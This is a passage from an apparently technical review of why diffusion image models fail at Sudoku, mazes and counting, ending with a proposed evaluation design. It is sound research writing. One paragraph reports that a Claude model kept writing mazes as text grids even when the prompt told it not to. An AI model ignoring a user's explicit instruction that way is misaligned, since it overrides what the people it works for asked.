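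The ordinary model has particular trouble correcting hidden mistakes early on. With eight wrong cells at the 10% mark, it left 18.5% of the hidden mistakes in place but only 0.2% of the visible ones. Painter-Thinker left 2.6% of the hidden mistakes and 0.2% of the visible ones.

In mazes, Skierś and colleagues either erased part of the correct route or diverted it into a dead end. Early in sampling, the ordinary model was far more likely to leave a diversion uncorrected than a gap, while Painter-Thinker handled the two about equally well. An ordinary diffusion model can therefore often repair a visible break, but it is less able to detect that an unbroken route goes the wrong way.

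Part of Painter-Thinker's early advantage probably comes from its ability to solve the puzzle again from the clues, which the ordinary model can rarely do. Skierś and colleagues also found more direct evidence that the looping revises guesses. They trained a simple classifier to read the Thinker's current guess from its internal values, and in up to a fifth of samples the guess broke more rules partway through a denoising step than at the start.

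### Where the added computation did not help

The Thinker needs an input image that lines up with the output. When Skierś and colleagues drew the Sudoku solution at a random position on a larger canvas and left the puzzle where it was, the model solved no puzzles, and its digits were no more accurate than chance. When they moved and resized the puzzle together with the solution, the model still solved only 3.4% of puzzles.

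The scene task has the same requirement. Given only a list of objects and relations, Painter-Thinker satisfied 51.2% of the relations, about as many as random placement would. It reached 89.4% only with an extra map that marked where objects could stand. A prompt for 37 sweets on a table includes no such map, so these results apply more directly to editing a picture than to generating one from text.

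Three geometric problems gave mixed results. In one, the model has to join given points into a closed outline that does not cross itself. Skierś and colleagues trained on small examples and tested on larger ones. With 13 to 15 corners, 86.9% of Painter-Thinker's outlines were valid, compared with 62.0% for an earlier diffusion model. But the two models were almost equal at drawing Steiner trees, the shortest networks that connect a set of points. With 41 to 50 points, about a third of each model's outputs were valid. Skierś and colleagues suggest that the Thinker helps when it can reject a candidate outright, but not when the task is to approach an optimum gradually.

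### Repeated denoising and step-by-step drawing

Ordinary denoising is one way to use more computation on a picture. *GenPlanner* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and Wieczorek, 2026) compared a U-Net that draws the route through a maze in one pass with U-Nets that draw it by repeated denoising. The table shows the share of drawings that connected the start to the goal.

| Maze width, in cells | One pass | Flow matching | Diffusion |
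|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.8% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.6% | 84.6% |
| 32 | 49.6% | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| 48 | 38.7% | 88.0% | 89.0% |

The gap grows with size, as one would expect if longer routes need more computation. But it has another possible explanation. The walls are random obstacles, so a maze can have several equally short routes, and the training picture shows only one. A one-pass network then has the same problem as the segmentation network with the road under the trees. Repeated denoising can settle on one route, which would help even if finding a route took no extra computation.

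Extra computation can also make results worse if every step has to produce a picture. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of Bagel to draw the whole route in a single edit and another to draw it bit by bit, as a series of pictures. Both were trained on the same hexagonal mazes, three cells wide. The step-by-step version needed 29 to 41 pictures per maze and took roughly 5 to 12 minutes, compared with 7.5 seconds for the single edit. It passed 18.7% of hexagonal mazes and 5.7% of square ones, while the single-edit version passed 23.3% and 30.0%. The step-by-step version's training pictures showed correct partial routes, but in the test it had to continue from its own pictures, so an early mistake could ruin every later picture.

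### Placing pieces one at a time

Zhao and colleagues used an entirely different generation method for their tangram task, in which a model arranges seven fixed shapes to match a description such as "perched bird". A layout is valid if it uses all seven shapes, none overlap and all connect. Their diffusion model adjusts the positions and angles of all the shapes at once.

The alternative adds one piece at a time, choosing from a list of placements that line up with a piece already on the board. A filter removes placements that would overlap another piece. Zhao and colleagues then improved this model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good finished layouts, and with tree search. The search simulates 200 possible continuations before each placement, and the model learns to imitate the choices that turn out best.

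They used the same methods on the rectangle-packing task described earlier.

| Method | Tangrams, valid | Easy rectangles, solved | Hard rectangles, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.0% | 88.5% | 21.0% |
| Diffusion with the strongest guidance | 4.3% | 97.0% | 15.5% |
| Piece by piece, with the overlap filter | 86.4% | 51.5% | 1.5% |
| Piece by piece, with reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
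| Piece by piece, with tree search | 99.3% | 96.0% | 51.0% |

The jump from 0% to 99.3% on tangrams is weak evidence about the effect of computation alone, because the representation, the training objective and the search all changed. The search also relies on a program that calculates the exact geometry, which Painter-Thinker did not have. Diffusion did not fail for lack of running time, since it took 233 seconds per tangram, compared with 124 for tree search.

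The middle rows partly separate the causes. On tangrams, most of the gain came from the representation. Choosing from aligned placements makes the pieces touch almost automatically, while a model that works with continuous positions has to land in a very small range of valid ones, consistent with the bound on success rates. On hard rectangles, the new representation alone did worse than diffusion, because a placement that fits now can leave no room for later pieces. Reinforcement learning raised success from 1.5% to 30%, and tree search raised it to 51%.

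### Whether a stronger loss could have done the same

Painter-Thinker shows that the model learned the Sudoku rules from the reconstruction loss once it had more computation, so the loss alone can't explain the original model's failure.

The inference is weaker for gaps in fences, because a mistake in a Sudoku picture covers more of the image. One cell takes up about 1.2% of it, roughly 30 times the share of the 20-by-20-pixel gap in the earlier fence example. An extreme puzzle also has only one correct answer, so the loss penalises every wrong digit directly. More computation might help less with a constraint whose violation hardly changes the loss.

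Defenders of the objective explanation can also reply that a better loss might have produced the same computation in the original network. As noted in the discussion of depth, the usual loss doesn't train one denoising step to leave anything useful for the next. A loss on the finished output, with corrections passed back through all the steps, would reward steps that work together.

Izermine, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning*, tested this idea on text tokens. Their task lists the one-way links in a graph and asks which of two points one can reach from a given start. They proved that a two-layer transformer, used as a flow model, can solve it with enough steps. Suppose a link leads from the start to A and another from A to B, while C is out of reach. The state begins with a weight of 1 on the start. Each step adds to every point half the weight of the points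 that link to it:

| Steps taken | Start | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

After two steps B has some weight and C has none, so the model outputs B. A point further away needs more steps but no more parameters.

The proof doesn't show that training finds this solution, and with the usual losses it apparently didn't. Izermine and colleagues found that two flow models trained in the standard way hardly improved with more steps. They then trained a model of similar size through its own sequence of steps, with a single loss on the final answer. It scored 12% with one step and about 97% with longer runs. This is good evidence for the reply, because the standard models could also take more steps, but the standard loss had not made those steps useful.

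However, Izermine and colleagues changed more than the loss. Their model's intermediate state is a list of internal values that the model turns into an answer only at the end. This gives it something like the Thinker's scratch space, which an ordinary pixel diffusion model lacks.

*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) also reports a similar gain on symbolic puzzles. The original flow model solved 13.1% of extreme Sudokus written as symbols. Feeding each prediction back in as an extra input raised this to 32.6%, and also training the network on predictions from its own multi-step runs raised it to 99.2%. The loss formula and network size stayed essentially the same.

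In *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*, Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026) used a plain squared error and added a hidden state that persists from one denoising step to the next. Their model solved 99.90% of extreme Sudokus, and versions without the hidden state did worse however many steps they took. Wiping the state partway through a run cut the solve rate from 82.5% to 58.0%. Training passed corrections back through four steps at a time, so this model, too, learned to make one step useful to the next.

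These methods make the two explanations harder to separate, because training the steps to work together changes both what the model learns from and what it computes. They also all work on symbols, so the network doesn't have to read or draw anything. A decisive test would be to train an unmodified pixel diffusion model through its own sampler on extreme Sudoku. The reward training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is similar in that it scores only finished pictures and leaves the architecture unchanged, but drawing the few objects in its prompts doesn't require long chains of dependent steps.

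## Whether failing models already have the needed ability

A denoiser can learn a constraint and still produce broken pictures if the sampler makes poor use of what it has learned. The training pictures may also be too few or too simple to bring the ability out. The remedy would then be a different sampler or different pictures, with the same network and loss. Both explanations so far assume instead that a failing model lacks a strong enough training signal or enough computation.

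### One Sudoku network, several samplers

Drozdova (2026, *Can Continuous-Time Diffusion Models Generate and Solve Globally Constrained Discrete Problems?*) trained small transformers on completed Sudoku grids, then had them generate new ones without clues. Nine numbers represent each of the 81 cells, one per possible digit, and the largest determines the digit. A generated grid is valid only if every row, column and box is correct.

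Some of the networks learned to predict the score (the direction of higher probability) and others the velocity. A deterministic sampler uses only the network's predictions, while a stochastic one also adds fresh noise at every step and corrects for it, as in the reward training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In theory, both samplers produce the same range of grids. The table shows how much they differed in practice, with 25,000 grids per row.

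| Network | Sampler | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|
| Score network, straight-line blend of data and noise | Deterministic | 0.03% |
| The same network | Constant added noise | 11.7% |
| The same network | Added noise that fades towards the end | 13.3% |
| Velocity network, straight-line blend | Deterministic | 0.35% |
| The same network | Added noise | 0.4–0.5% |
| Score network, cosine blend | Deterministic | 0.15% |
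| The same network | "DDPM" | 83.6% |

The first network produced about eight valid grids out of 25,000 with one sampler and about 3,000 with another, so its weights already held much of what it needed to satisfy the rules. Noise hardly helped the velocity network, so a better sampler can't make up for what a network hasn't learned. The gains from noise are slightly inflated because Drozdova reports each sampler at its best noise level.

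The 83.6% comes from a separately trained network, so the fair comparison is with that network's own 0.15%. Drozdova's sampler also differs from the textbook DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model) sampler. At each step, it blends the network's prediction of the clean grid with entirely new noise, slightly less than before, whereas the textbook version makes a small move away from the current noisy grid. With the same network and the same 400 steps, the textbook version gave 2.65% valid grids.

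A high share of valid grids can hide a lack of variety. In one run, Drozdova set the sampler's noise to zero and switched off dropout, which randomly sets a few of the network's internal values to zero. The model generated 25,000 valid but identical grids.

Drozdova also looked for a warning sign of failure in the entropy of the grids. Entropy is low when the numbers in each cell clearly favour one digit and high when they are spread over several. The reported correlations between entropy late in sampling and the number of broken Sudoku rules are all negative, down to −0.91 for the straight-line blend. Drozdova interprets this as lower entropy predicting fewer violations. But a negative correlation means that grids with lower entropy broke more rules, so either the sign or the interpretation is wrong. The sign could be right, since too little noise made samples collapse early into invalid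 grids, which could have low entropy. Entropy is not a usable check until someone recomputes the correlation.

The same kind of network can also solve puzzles. Drozdova fixed the clues and generated grids in batches of 512 until one was valid. This solved all 2,280 hard puzzles, taking an average of 3.5 batches with re-noising and 8.9 with the stochastic sampler. The method is best-of-N sampling with N in the thousands, and it needs a rule-based checker to find the valid grid. The networks can therefore generate correct solutions, but usually with low probability.

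### Samplers that drop early mistakes

Drozdova, Nguyen and Fleuret (2026), in *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct*, explain why re-noising helps so much. Write the noisy grid as x = αx₀ + βε, where x₀ is the clean grid, ε is random noise, and α rises towards 1 as the noise shrinks. The network predicts a clean grid x̂₀ from x. With primes for the values at the next, less noisy step, the two updates are:

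$$\text{DDPM:}\quad x' = \alpha'\hat{x}_0 + B\,(x-\alpha\hat{x}_0) + \text{a little noise}$$

$$\text{Re-noising:}\quad x' = \alpha'\hat{x}_0 + \beta'\varepsilon$$

The factor B is close to 1 for small steps. If α goes from 0.60 to 0.61, for example, B is about 0.965. Suppose one of the numbers in a cell should be 0 and the network correctly predicts 0, but the noisy grid has 0.6 there because earlier steps moved it towards the wrong digit. DDPM draws the next value from a distribution centred near 0.58, so almost all of the error remains. Re-noising draws it from a wide distribution centred near 0, which removes the bias towards the wrong digit.

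Drozdova and colleagues applied both samplers to the same trained networks. They also tested a change to training that they call self-correction. The network predicts a clean grid from a noisy one, the program adds a smaller amount of noise to that prediction, and the network learns to recover the original valid grid. This trains the network on its own mistakes, which ordinary training doesn't include. The table gives the share of valid outputs.

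| Task | DDPM | Re-noising | DDPM after self-correction training | Re-noising after self-correction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with 21 clues | 31% | 95% | 87% | 98% |
| Extreme Sudoku | 5% | 26% | 22% | 49% |
| Completing a 14-queens board | 53% | 83% | 74% | 89% |
| Which of 12 points are connected | 80% | 97% | 88% | 99% |
| The same with 18 points, after training on 12 | 67% | 95% | 77% | 99% |

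The second column shows that the networks learned most of the rules from an ordinary denoising loss. The gain from self-correction suggests that DDPM fails because it leads the network into states that did not occur in training. Training on randomly corrupted grids also helped, but less than training on the network's own errors.

Extreme Sudoku is the exception. Re-noising raised the pass rate fivefold, but three-quarters of attempts still failed. In 62% of those failures, the network had predicted a valid grid at some point during sampling and then lost it, which suggests that the sampler still causes some of the failures. The other 38% never reached a valid grid, which fits a shortage of computation.

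Most of these tests use symbols, but one uses pictures. Drozdova and colleagues took a published model that draws Sudoku grids with handwritten digits and changed only its sampler. The share of hard puzzles it solved rose from 0.8% to 65.7%, the latter measured on 1,000 puzzles. This weakens one argument for the capability explanation, because the ordinary diffusion model that Painter-Thinker outperformed on handwritten Sudoku may also have learned more of the rules than its 8.3% on hard puzzles suggests. Running that model with re-noising would show how much more.

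Re-noising probably won't transfer directly to photographs. It keeps only what the network's clean prediction contains, so it would lose the texture and fine detail that a photograph's noisy state also carries. Drozdova and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool and don't recommend it as a general sampler. Self-correction training avoids this problem in principle, but they tested it only on puzzles.

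### Learning from very small mazes

A model's training data can also keep it from showing an ability it has. Before any training on AMAZE mazes, Bagel solved none of them on its first attempt. Zhou and colleagues then trained it on the smallest puzzles, 800 three-by-three mazes for each of four shapes (square, triangular, hexagonal and circular). After that training, it solved 11.54% of a test set with mazes up to 16 cells wide, more than any of the commercial models solved without it. A few thousand tiny examples can't have taught it everything about finding routes through larger mazes, so it probably had some of the ability beforehand.

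Training on one maze shape also helped with others. A copy trained only on small hexagonal mazes solved 40% of the triangular mazes within five attempts, more than a copy trained on triangular ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that hexagonal mazes allow more directions of movement, so a model that can handle them can also handle the simpler shapes. Training on hexagonal mazes eight cells wide improved results for every shape.

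The queens puzzle shows the opposite pattern. After training on four-by-four boards, the model solved every board of that size and none of the larger ones, which looks like memorisation. Training on seven-by-seven boards gave some transfer.

Even after training on mazes eight cells wide, the model solved almost none of the largest mazes. It rarely crossed walls, but it left the unjoined stretches of path described at the start. Zhou and colleagues presume that longer routes are harder to keep consistent. The training data seems to matter at least as much, since the Bagel model that Skierś and colleagues fine-tuned covered nearly the whole correct route, so the same architecture can join the two ends.

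Adding more training mazes of the same size helped little. Increasing the number of eight-cell mazes from 800 to 1,600 raised the pass rate from 65.2% to 68.1%, and using 6,400 mazes brought no further gain. Longer training helped more, and the results were still improving when training stopped.

Extra attempts helped the model less than they would have if it had the ability and only bad luck in sampling hid it. With an 11.54% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, and all mazes equally hard, it would solve about 46% of mazes at least once. It solved 23.6%, so its successes were concentrated on the same mazes, presumably the small ones. Zhou and colleagues also compared the model with human volunteers, letting it make as many drawings as it could in the time a person took. Its success rate hardly changed as that time increased. Video generators behave similarly. *Video Models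 Reason Early* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra candidates improved reliability by 10–20%, but notes that brute-force sampling stops helping on hard mazes.

### How many pictures it takes to learn to count

Models may miscount because large numbers of objects are rare in their training data. By the earlier estimate, scenes with more than five objects make up less than 2% of samples. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, tested this explanation by training diffusion models of about 90 million weights from scratch on their own rendered scenes of spheres and cubes. The models had to give two objects the right colours, place one object at the right angle to another, or draw the right number of spheres, from one to ten. Some training sets had equal numbers of examples in each category, and others followed the skewed frequency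 of number words in a large set of web captions.

The skew mattered less than expected. The models got colours and positions right more than 90% of the time, even with skewed data and only 2,000 pictures. Counting was nearly perfect with 2,000 pictures because the models had memorised them. Accuracy dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn from. It recovered with 100,000, whether or not the data were skewed.

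Jeong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the complexity of the scenes. When they added objects to the colour and position tasks, up to the counting task's maximum of ten, accuracy with 10,000 training pictures fell on those tasks too, although less than it did for counting. When they confined the spheres to fixed sectors of the picture, so that the model had fewer arrangements to learn, counting improved a great deal at every training set size.

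These results support the data explanation, since the same network with the same loss learned to count to ten once it had enough pictures. But they also give evidence of a weak training signal. At 10,000 pictures, counting accuracy peaked early in training and then declined, with the larger numbers failing first, while the training loss kept falling smoothly. Changes that lowered the loss were therefore making the counts worse. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 1,500 captioned pictures, the loss also fell and counting got worse, although positions improved.

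More data also helped less with unfamiliar combinations. Jeong and colleagues left out certain pairs during training, such as a particular colour with a particular number, although the model saw each colour and each number in other pairs. Accuracy on the missing pairs fell as they left out more of them, and it fell most for positions. No training set is likely to contain 37 red sweets inside a closed fence. A model that can do each part separately may still be unable to combine them, even if it has seen enough sweets.

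### What happens to the number inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the requested number in the internal values of image generators. If it never arrives, no sampler could recover it.

Yue and Vance found that large numbers can be read off, in the right order, from the encoded prompt that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium receives, and that the number word affects the picture in the first few denoising steps. But in the earlier test with fixed starting noise, requests above about ten barely changed this model's count. Yue and Vance extended that test by also changing the noise. The table gives the average size of the change in log(count + 1), where 0.5 corresponds to a factor of about 1.65. The last column gives the correlation between small versions of the two pictures for large requests, where 1 means an identical layout.

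| What changed | Change in count, requests of 2, 4 and 8 | Change in count, requests of 12, 20 and 30 | Layout kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number in the prompt | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| The whole starting noise | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Only the fine detail of the noise | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.74 |

When the requested number is small, changing it affects the count far more than changing the starting noise does. When the requested number is large, the two changes affect the count about equally, and changing the number moves the count in no consistent direction. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) concludes that the starting noise determines the layout and the requested count does not. Yue and Vance's results are consistent with this conclusion about the layout, but they show that the count still varies within a layout, even when only the fine detail of the noise changes.

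In the next experiment, the sampler started from a noisy grid that already contained the right number of the requested objects, instead of from pure noise. People found the exact number in 59% of the results, compared with 4% when only the prompt specified it. The model can therefore draw many separate objects, but it lacks the step that turns a number into an arrangement. This doesn't show that the model can count, because the grid already contained the right number. Attempts to strengthen the number's influence directly, by amplifying it or fine-tuning on counted crowds, did not give it a clear direction.

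Other probes gave similar results. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how internal features of a diffusion model influence one another, identifies a feature that becomes more active as the number of objects grows but doesn't encode an exact count. The researchers also amplified the features for particular number words in prompts that asked for five objects. The average was 5.31 objects without amplification, 5.49 with "four" amplified and 6.44 with "five" amplified. Amplifying a larger number word always produced more objects than amplifying a smaller one, but the word never determined the total.

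Boo, Kim and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *CountSteer*, that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is implicitly aware of whether its count is right. They recorded internal values while the model drew one to four objects and found that their averages differed between correct and incorrect pictures. Pushing the values towards the "correct" average during the first ten steps raised accuracy from 50% to 54%. On 100 test images that is four more correct pictures, which could easily be chance. The counting was also done by a vision-language model, which can miscount. The difference in internal values may reflect something simpler than awareness, such as how crowded the emerging picture is.

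### Judging a route and drawing one

An ability could also show up in recognition before drawing. Someone who can tell that a route crosses a wall knows something about mazes, even if they draw badly. Nano Banana Pro seems to be an example, as it scored 93.3% on judging maze routes in one study but 4.8% on drawing them in AMAZE.

The two figures are not comparable, mainly because the 93.3% reflects the judgements of a vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, on pictures that Nano Banana Pro had edited. The figure comes from *SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways for models to mark up pictures while answering questions about them. Nano Banana Pro produces no text answer, so the researchers passed its edited pictures to Gemini. Gemini scored 99.3% on the same mazes without any help, so Nano Banana Pro's drawings may have made the answers slightly worse.

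The tasks also differ in almost every other respect.

| | Judging, in *SketchVLM* | Drawing, in AMAZE |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size | 3 by 3 cells | 3 to 16 cells wide |
| Maze shape | Square | Square, triangular, hexagonal and circular |
| What the model receives | A maze and a list of moves | A maze |
| What it has to do | Say whether the moves reach the goal | Find the route and draw it |
| Score from guessing | 50% | Almost 0% |

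Checking a list of moves is easier than finding one, because each move only requires looking at the next cell, and the correct routes in Collins and colleagues' mazes are at most eight moves long. A wrong drawing can also come from poor drawing rather than poor planning. Nano Banana Pro avoided ordering errors in only 39% of puzzles that require joining numbered dots in order, which involve no route-finding.

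Collins and colleagues also tested ThinkMorph, a model built on Bagel and trained to edit pictures as it reasons. It classified 62.5% of the routes correctly, not far above chance, although its training had included a similar maze task. So, at least in this family, models are not reliably better at recognizing correct routes than at drawing them.

A very high score on mazes doesn't show that a model can plan a route visually. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave vision-language models 110 maze pictures and asked for the shortest route as a list of moves. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 standard mazes, but only 15 with its reasoning switched off.

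Where the reasoning was visible, as in Anthropic's Claude models, the models consistently wrote the maze out as a grid of text and then tried one route after another, backing up when they hit a wall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when the prompt told it not to. GPT-5.5 may work the same way, but the evidence is indirect. Its score rises with the amount of reasoning and falls on mazes that need a long search. It got four of ten 20-by-20 mazes right, and three of those four had no route.

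Rodríguez Salgado then gave two Claude models the correct text grid instead of the picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 mazes, up from 6, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90, up from 31. The models had mostly struggled to read the picture, and they searched well once they had the correct walls.

This matters for image generators that include a language model, because the language model can find a route in text before any drawing starts. A correct drawing from such a system would not show that its denoiser can solve mazes, and a wrong drawing might come from the denoiser failing to follow the language model's correct route.

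## An evaluation that would separate the explanations

A study to separate the explanations should train small denoisers from scratch, without an attached language model, because the language model can do the planning. It should vary the objective, the computation, the sampler and the training data, separately and in combination, and test every version on the same puzzles.

### Three puzzles and four changes

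A program can generate and check all the puzzles, on a canvas 256 pixels wide.

In the route puzzle, the model receives a maze of 16 by 16 cells with two marked cells and has to draw the only route between them. The puzzle's size is the number of moves on the route. In the counting puzzle, the model receives a number and has to draw that many separate discs, and that number is the size. In the loop puzzle, the model receives red and blue dots and has to draw one closed line with every red dot inside and every blue dot outside. The size is the number of dots. To ensure a solution exists, the program draws a loop first and then scatters dots on both sides of it.

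| What changes | Standard version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Squared error | Squared error plus a topological term |
| Computation | Ordinary denoiser | Denoiser with a small network that loops before each step |
| Sampler | DDPM | Re-noising |
| Training data | Sizes up to 16 | The same number of puzzles, with sizes up to 32 |

The study also needs a third version of the objective, with a control term, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of network for each puzzle. Training runs can differ, so the study should train each kind three times, which makes 108 networks across the three puzzles. Each network can then run with both samplers without further training.

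With 400 test puzzles at each of six sizes (8, 16, 24, 32, 48 and 64), the study needs 518,400 images. This is feasible, since Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, generated 258,048 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a much larger model, in about 100 hours on data-centre graphics processors.

The evaluation should test the factors in combination, even though changing one at a time would take fewer runs, because the effect of one change can depend on another. Drozdova and colleagues tested their samplers on networks with and without self-correction training. On Sudoku with 21 clues, re-noising added 64 percentage points to the pass rate of the ordinary network but only 11 to that of the self-corrected one, which already solved 87%. On extreme Sudoku, it added 21 points for the ordinary network and 27 for the self-corrected one. The gains from re-noising and self-correction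 training largely overlap on the easier puzzles but add up on the harder ones, so the evaluation has to compare versions at sizes where pass rates are well away from both 0 and 100%.

Depth and data interact too. In the graph experiments of Ye and colleagues, extra layers didn't help as long as the training graphs rewarded a shortcut. Changing only the depth would have made it seem irrelevant.

The effect of the sampler can also depend on the kind of image. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) varied only the sampler's settings on three sets of images. Increasing the sampling steps from 25 to 100 reduced counting errors on synthetic images but often did not reduce errors in the number of fingers on hands. None of these studies varied all four factors.

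### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen if a single explanation were entirely correct.

| Change or measurement | Objective too weak | Too little computation | Sampler wastes the ability | Training data too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological term added | Pass rate rises at all sizes | Little change past the limit | Little change | Little change past the training sizes |
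| Loops added | Little change | Collapse moves to a larger size | Little change | Little change past the training sizes |
| Re-noising used | Little change | Little change past the limit | Large rise with the same weights | Little change past the training sizes |
| Larger training puzzles | Little change | No change, or a fall | Little change | Collapse moves to the new largest training size |
| Unmodified model, pass rate against size | Gradual decline | Collapse at a size that depends on depth | Gradual decline, with frequent success in repeated draws | Collapse just past the largest training size |

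The possible fall under "too little computation" reflects the shortcut that Ye and colleagues' networks learned from graphs too large for them.

The predictions about depth apply best to the route puzzle, because each stretch of a route depends on the one before. Counting doesn't have to be sequential, and a network that fails on 48 discs may have been trained on too few crowded pictures.

### Pass rate against size

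Errors on individual moves make the pass rate decline gradually as routes get longer, while a depth limit makes it collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it draws a route of n moves correctly with probability qⁿ. A better objective that halves the error per move, from 3% to 1.5%, then raises the pass rate at every size. A depth limit depends on the number of layers. By the 3^L formula of Ye and colleagues, it is 27 steps with three layers and 81 with four. The table compares the two kinds of failure, assuming that a model within its depth limit succeeds 98% of the time.

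| Route length, in moves | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% error per move | 78% | 61% | 38% | 14% |
| 1.5% error per move | 89% | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| Depth limit of 27 moves | 98% | 98% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Depth limit of 81 moves | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The shape of the curve of pass rate against route length shows which repair was needed, whereas a shift to the right doesn't, because both repairs let the model handle longer routes. If errors are independent, the negative logarithm of the pass rate is proportional to route length, so it doubles from 16 moves to 32 and again from 32 to 64. If the model has a depth limit, the negative logarithm stays near zero until routes exceed that limit, then jumps.

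The size of the jump between depths also indicates how information spreads through the network. If each layer triples the reach, one extra layer moves the collapse from 27 moves to 81. If each layer passes information only to neighbouring cells, doubling the number of layers doubles the reach. The study should therefore train a few more networks that differ only in the number of loops.

For mazes, the curve's horizontal axis should be route length, because grids of the same width can have short or long routes. *Video Models Reason Early* tested video generators on mazes in which a character has to avoid holes in the ice. On grids eight cells wide, the best-screened attempts succeeded on 7.5% of mazes with the goal in the far corner and 62.2% of mazes with the goal in a random place. Success fell as routes got longer (a correlation of −0.81) and had almost no relation to the number of holes.

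The same experiments suggest that not every collapse is a depth limit. Success fell sharply beyond about 12 moves. The researchers suspected that the clip was too short for the character to finish the route, so they started a new clip from the last frame of the previous one. On routes of 10 to 13 moves, success rose from 7% with ordinary best-of-N to 67%. The chained version used up to three times as much computation and also picked its attempts better, but better picking alone reached only 16%. An image generator could run into a similar limit if the corridors became too thin for it to draw, so the route puzzle always uses the same maze grid and varies only the distance between the marked cells.

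The curve should show the share of exactly correct pictures. A score with partial credit, like the average pass score on AMAZE, can make a sudden drop look gradual, because a model that reliably draws the first 27 moves of a route still earns some credit on a 32-move route.

### Controls

**A control loss without topology.** The topological term acts on a few critical pixels, so a control term can push the same number of randomly chosen pixels towards their correct values. The two terms should have gradients of equal size, as in the work of Chongpermwattanapol and colleagues. They matched the sizes once, when the topological term first became active, but gradients change during training, so matching them again at regular intervals is safer. If both terms raise the pass rate equally, the gain came from the extra weight on getting individual pixels right.

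**Equal computation.** Looping adds operations, so the ordinary denoiser should be wide enough to use the same number per image. The result may still depend on what that number is. With about 10¹² operations per image, the standard Painter-Thinker of Skierś and colleagues solved almost no extreme Sudokus. A version that carried its internal state between denoising steps and did most of its looping early solved 47% with the same number of operations. A comparison at only one level of computation could support either conclusion, so the study should plot the pass rate against computation.

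Extra computation can also go into repeated draws, so a looping model that uses eight times as much computation per image as the baseline should beat the best of eight baseline pictures. If the baseline has a 10% success rate on every puzzle, eight draws contain a correct picture 57% of the time. This comparison favours the baseline, because the study has a checker that recognises the correct picture and users often have no such checker. In Bhatnagar's tests, a perfect picker found a correct image among 16 for 75.6% of prompts, while a vision-language model used as the picker found one for 58.8%.

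None of the test puzzles should appear in the training set, and sizes 48 and 64 should be used only for testing, as Zhou and colleagues did with their largest mazes.

The counting puzzle also needs a search for copied pictures, because a model can pass by reproducing a training image. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025), a U-Net and a diffusion transformer trained on pictures of sums at first drew sums that were mostly wrong and then, with more training, learned to reproduce pictures from the training set.

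The study should use a checker that people have validated. Fu and colleagues trained a counting network on pictures with zero to three copies of each shape, although the generator's training pictures never had more than one. The counter's training data therefore included the mistakes it was supposed to catch, and the counter was more than 99.9% accurate on generated pictures. For photographs of hands, they used a second classifier to set aside images too deformed to count. The study should report such images separately, because they would otherwise look like miscounts.

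The checker must also be independent of the training signal. Bhatnagar compared a reward-trained model with the best of 16 images from the original model. A detector similar to the one used as the reward accepted 90% of the reward-trained model's correct images but 79% of the original model's. The gap between the models was 10.8 percentage points when measured by the detector and 5.5 when judged by people. A topological loss could bias a checker's results in the same way if both used the same threshold and connectivity rule. The checker should therefore use its own threshold and require lines of a minimum thickness.

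People should then judge a sample of pictures from every version of the model, half that passed and half that failed. If they find no mistakes among 100 passes, the true share of false passes is probably below 3%.

The evaluator should name one main comparison for each explanation before generating any test images, as Bhatnagar did for a single comparison. If a study makes 20 independent comparisons and no change has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The evaluator should also tune settings such as the sampler's noise level on a separate set of puzzles. Drozdova and colleagues tuned theirs on validation puzzles, then ran the test set once for each trained network.

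### How many images the comparison needs

Suppose one version of the model has a true pass rate p₁ and another has p₂, and their average is p̄. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each version needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

images. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance.

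| True pass rates | Images per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 387 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,563 |
| 1% and 5% | 284 |

This is why the design uses 400 puzzles per size. The puzzles must all be different, because ten pictures of the same maze tend to succeed or fail together and so give less information than one picture each of ten mazes.

Using the same puzzles and the same starting noise for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a change turns 14% of the pictures from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, which raises the pass rate by 10 points. About 140 matched pairs are then enough to detect the difference, compared with 387 images per version without matching.

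Evaluating more images measures one trained network more precisely, but it doesn't show whether another training run of the same set-up would give the same result, so it can't make up for too few training runs.

### Low rates and near-zero rates

If each draw succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N draws is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

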